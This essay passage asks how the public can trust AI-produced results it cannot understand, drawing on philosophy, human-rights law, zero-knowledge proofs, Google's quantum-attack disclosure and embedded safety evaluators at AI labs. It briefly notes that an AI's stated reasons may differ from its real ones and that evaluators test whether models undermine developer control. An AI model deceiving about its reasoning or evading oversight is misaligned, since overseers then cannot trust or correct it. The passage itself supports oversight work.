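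On this view, a patient can sensibly take a pill that neither she nor her doctor can explain. But somebody has to have the evidence, and outsiders need some way to judge that person. Hardwig says a layperson may reasonably ask whether an expert has a stake in the answer and whether other experts disagree. Under outcomes-only delivery, the developer has an obvious stake, and outside experts lack the evidence needed to disagree. If the AI found the cure in a way the developer's own staff can't follow, no person has the evidence.

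An independent trial largely solves this problem for a pill, since doctors with no stake in the company that developed it can count how many patients recover. But the doctors can vouch only for what they measured, so a patient who worries about effects in twenty years still has to trust the company.

### Being treated and being governed

Other philosophers have asked when people are owed an explanation even if they have good reason to trust the result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the principles behind a society's main institutions must be public, so that everyone can know and accept them, and know that others do too. *Political Liberalism* (1993) added that citizens should be able to support these principles with common sense and undisputed science. This publicity condition applies to constitutions, courts and the rules of property and taxation, so it has little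 bearing on medicines. But it would rule out a tax system based on an economic theory available only to the developer's AI, even if the system made people richer.

Bernard Williams objected to rule by an informed few. He was criticizing Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who thought that enlightened people might rightly act on moral reasons they could not safely teach to everyone else. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Such an arrangement divides society into those who know its real justification and those they manage, and it works only while the second group remains ignorant of that justification.

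Williams's criticism applies if the developer uses its services to steer the country towards hidden aims. It also applies to some extent if the developer keeps people ignorant when they could have understood, and then cites their ignorance as a reason to leave decisions to the AI. It doesn't apply when a patient simply doesn't understand biochemistry, or when a supplier openly admits that it withholds its methods to protect a lead, because the country can then object or look for another supplier.

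In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what options they get. Both states and companies use these systems, so his argument covers a developer that provides public services. Lazar argues that people with this kind of power must be able to explain their decisions to the community they govern. Otherwise, reasonably competent members of that community can't tell whether those in power have the right to make the decisions or are making them properly.

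People who can't tell a legitimate power from an illegitimate one don't know when to resist. That is a serious practical problem if they already depend on a provider that could cut them off at will. It remains a problem even if, as some philosophers reply, a government can be legitimate when ordinary people can't know that it is.

Suppose the developer's AI allocates public housing in a city and halves the average wait. A woman it turns down will want to know which rule it applied, what facts it relied on and who can reverse the decision. The developer can tell her this without revealing how it trained the model, so having to explain decisions would barely reduce its lead. However, an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The city could reduce this risk by writing the rules itself and having officials recheck a random sample of cases. They would catch decisions that broke the rules,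 but not a subtle bias where the rules left room for judgment.

The same duty can apply to a pill if a government makes it compulsory. Parents who must vaccinate a child before she can attend school deserve to see the trial results and the known risks, and to hear why the government thinks the evidence justifies compulsion. They can judge that decision reasonably well without learning how the vaccine works.

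### A right to share in science

These arguments concern power, so they don't entitle a patient who freely chooses a pill to know how it works. Human rights law may entitle her to know. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". According to Treatment Action Group (2020), governments and lawyers have acted on this right so rarely that scholars call it "the forgotten human right".

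The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads it as requiring more than a supply of cures, although cures alone would seem to satisfy its wording. *General comment No. 25* (2020), which the committee issued, lists vaccines and fertilizers as benefits of science, along with scientific knowledge itself and the help that science gives people in becoming critical citizens. The Global Campus of Human Rights emphasizes that the right has a strong participatory element. On the committee's reading, people who received every cure but no explanations would get only part of what they are owed.

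This reading has limited legal force. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that general comments are not binding. The treaty's obligations also fall on states, so a patient could not use it to sue an AI company directly. The United States, where several leading developers are based, signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it. Article 15 also protects the material interests of people who produce scientific work, which gives inventors some claim to profit from what they know. Patent law offers one compromise by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how their inventions work. A developer that relied on secrecy alone would give the public less than a patent holder does.

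The treaty allows governments to limit the right by law for the general welfare of a democratic society. Security sometimes justifies such limits. Nobody is owed instructions for making a virus more contagious, and the public would gain nothing from detailed instructions for attacking software that hospitals still use. A government could also reasonably withhold a method of training more powerful AI if it judged that a rival would use the method recklessly.

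Security still can't justify withholding something harmless, such as the recipe for a diabetes drug. The treaty also requires limits to be set by law, and a company's private policy is not a law.

### Checking a proof by computer

Even when secrecy is justified, outsiders may be able to check some of the developer's claims. The cleanest method comes from mathematics, where a developer can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and anyone can then run a small, well-studied program that confirms each step follows from the last. They do not have to understand the proof, which may be thousands of pages long. OpenAI supplied proofs in this form for nearly half of its 722 manuscripts.

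A proof-checking program confirms that a statement is true, but a person still has to decide whether it is the right statement to prove. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts patients by urgency, and the developer proves that the software never lists a patient before a more urgent one. Software that always returned an empty list would pass, so the hospital also has to require that every patient appears exactly once. Nobody knows how to write down a complete requirement for a goal such as "treats patients fairly".

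Publishing the proof also lets a sufficiently capable reader, or a rival's AI, extract the ideas in it. A developer that wants to convince people while keeping those ideas secret needs a different kind of proof.

### Proving that a secret exists

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Geometry- and Topology-Informed Quantum Computing* (2026) uses a puzzle about networks as the simplest example. Each of the networks below has four numbered points and three links.

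| Network | Links |
|---|---|
| A | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 |
| B | 2–4, 4–1, 1–3 |
| C | 3–4, 4–1, 1–2 |

Everyone can see networks A and B. Alice says they are the same network with the points renumbered, and she knows the renumbering: 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. She wants to convince Bob that the networks are the same without telling him the renumbering.

Alice renumbers B at random to make C, and shows C to Bob. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Alice has to show how to turn B into C, which in this case means swapping points 2 and 3. If it lands tails, she has to show how to turn A into C, so she combines her secret renumbering with the swap: 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. Bob checks her answer against the links. He never sees both answers for the same C, because together they would give him the secret.

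If A and B were different networks, no C could match both, and Alice would fail at least half the time. They repeat the process with a new random C each time, so the chance of a cheat passing *k* rounds is at most (1/2)^*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

Bob learns nothing about Alice's secret because he could have produced the same record without it. He could toss the coin first, renumber the network assigned to that side, and write down the result as C. With only four points, Bob could solve the puzzle himself, so real proofs use problems that are too hard for that.

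### Google's hidden attack

In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof for a real secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a future quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a computer, could break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high. Nobody has built a machine that large, but people who depend on this cryptography would need years to replace it.

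Babbush and colleagues wanted to warn them without publishing the circuits, the sequences of operations an attacker would run. An estimate without evidence would have been hard to believe, and Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out that it could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

They therefore proved a fact about an ordinary computer program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the proof shows that the program ran correctly and returned 5, but a reader can't tell that they weren't 1 and 4. In Google's version, the secret input was a circuit. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and reported upper limits on the number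 of qubits and operations the circuit used.

In the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Marin Ivezic called the proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Symbolic Software (2026) thought it a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent. But the proof does not establish the headline estimate that an attack would take minutes. It covers a circuit for one step, which the full attack repeats many times, and the estimate also depends on assumptions about future hardware. Random tests can also miss rare errors. A circuit that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass all 9,024 tests about 41% of the time, although errors that rare would not ruin this attack.

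A proof about a program also depends on the program being correct. In April, the security company Trail of Bits found flaws in Google's program and used them to produce a false proof, which Google's original software accepted. The proof certified a circuit that supposedly performed the required calculation without any of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the program, and its scientific results were unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the flaws because Google had published the program. If a developer kept its checking program private, outsiders could not inspect it for flaws.

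By 2 June, other researchers had reproduced and improved the secret circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). A zero-knowledge proof hides the method, but it gives rivals unusually reliable evidence that the result is possible, including the exact performance they have to match. Some of them may already have been close, so it's unclear how much Google's announcement helped.

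Proof of what a computer did could help people who use hosted software or an automated public service. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each reply came from it. In the housing example, inspectors could examine a model once, and every applicant could then confirm that the same model had handled her case, but she still wouldn't know whether it had treated her fairly. Nor could such a proof show that a pill cures anyone, because it covers only what happened in the computer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At that rate, a decision that normally costs one cent would cost most of a dollar.

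### Inspectors who cannot publish everything

Confidential inspection can check more than any mathematical proof can, because inspectors can read records, ask questions and follow up on what surprises them. Drug regulators have done this for decades. A company that makes a drug ingredient can file its manufacturing process confidentially with the US Food and Drug Administration, which can review it without showing it to the drug company that buys the ingredient.

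AI companies began something similar in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Instead, evaluators would see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

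METR's report on Anthropic's research speed was heavily redacted, though METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but its team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. Without the evidence, readers can't tell which end of that range to worry about.

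Redactions may matter less for other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside four companies. The evaluators stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions. A rival gains more from learning why a company's research is fast than where its monitoring is weak, so inspectors can probably publish more about safety than about research methods.

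OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to what he promised. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can examine at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning, but may not publish results about it. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report.

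Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during training, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions limit its conclusions.

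METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

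Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can talk freely only to approved OpenAI employees and can't read the company's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions matter because assessors who see only what they ask for tend to miss problems they haven't thought of.

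Even with better access, METR's staff probably couldn't follow the reasoning behind a cure designed by the leading developer's AI if the developer's own staff couldn't. They could check how the company tests the AI, whether it hides failed trials and who has access to the model, but they would still need results from patients to find out whether the drug works, and years to find out about slow harms. And if only an inspector understood the reasoning behind a public decision, that would not satisfy a duty to explain the decision to the people it affects.

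Inspectors at AI companies also lack the power that makes drug regulators effective. A drug company that refuses to show the regulator its data can't sell the drug. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee, and can tell the public, but it can't stop OpenAI from using the model.
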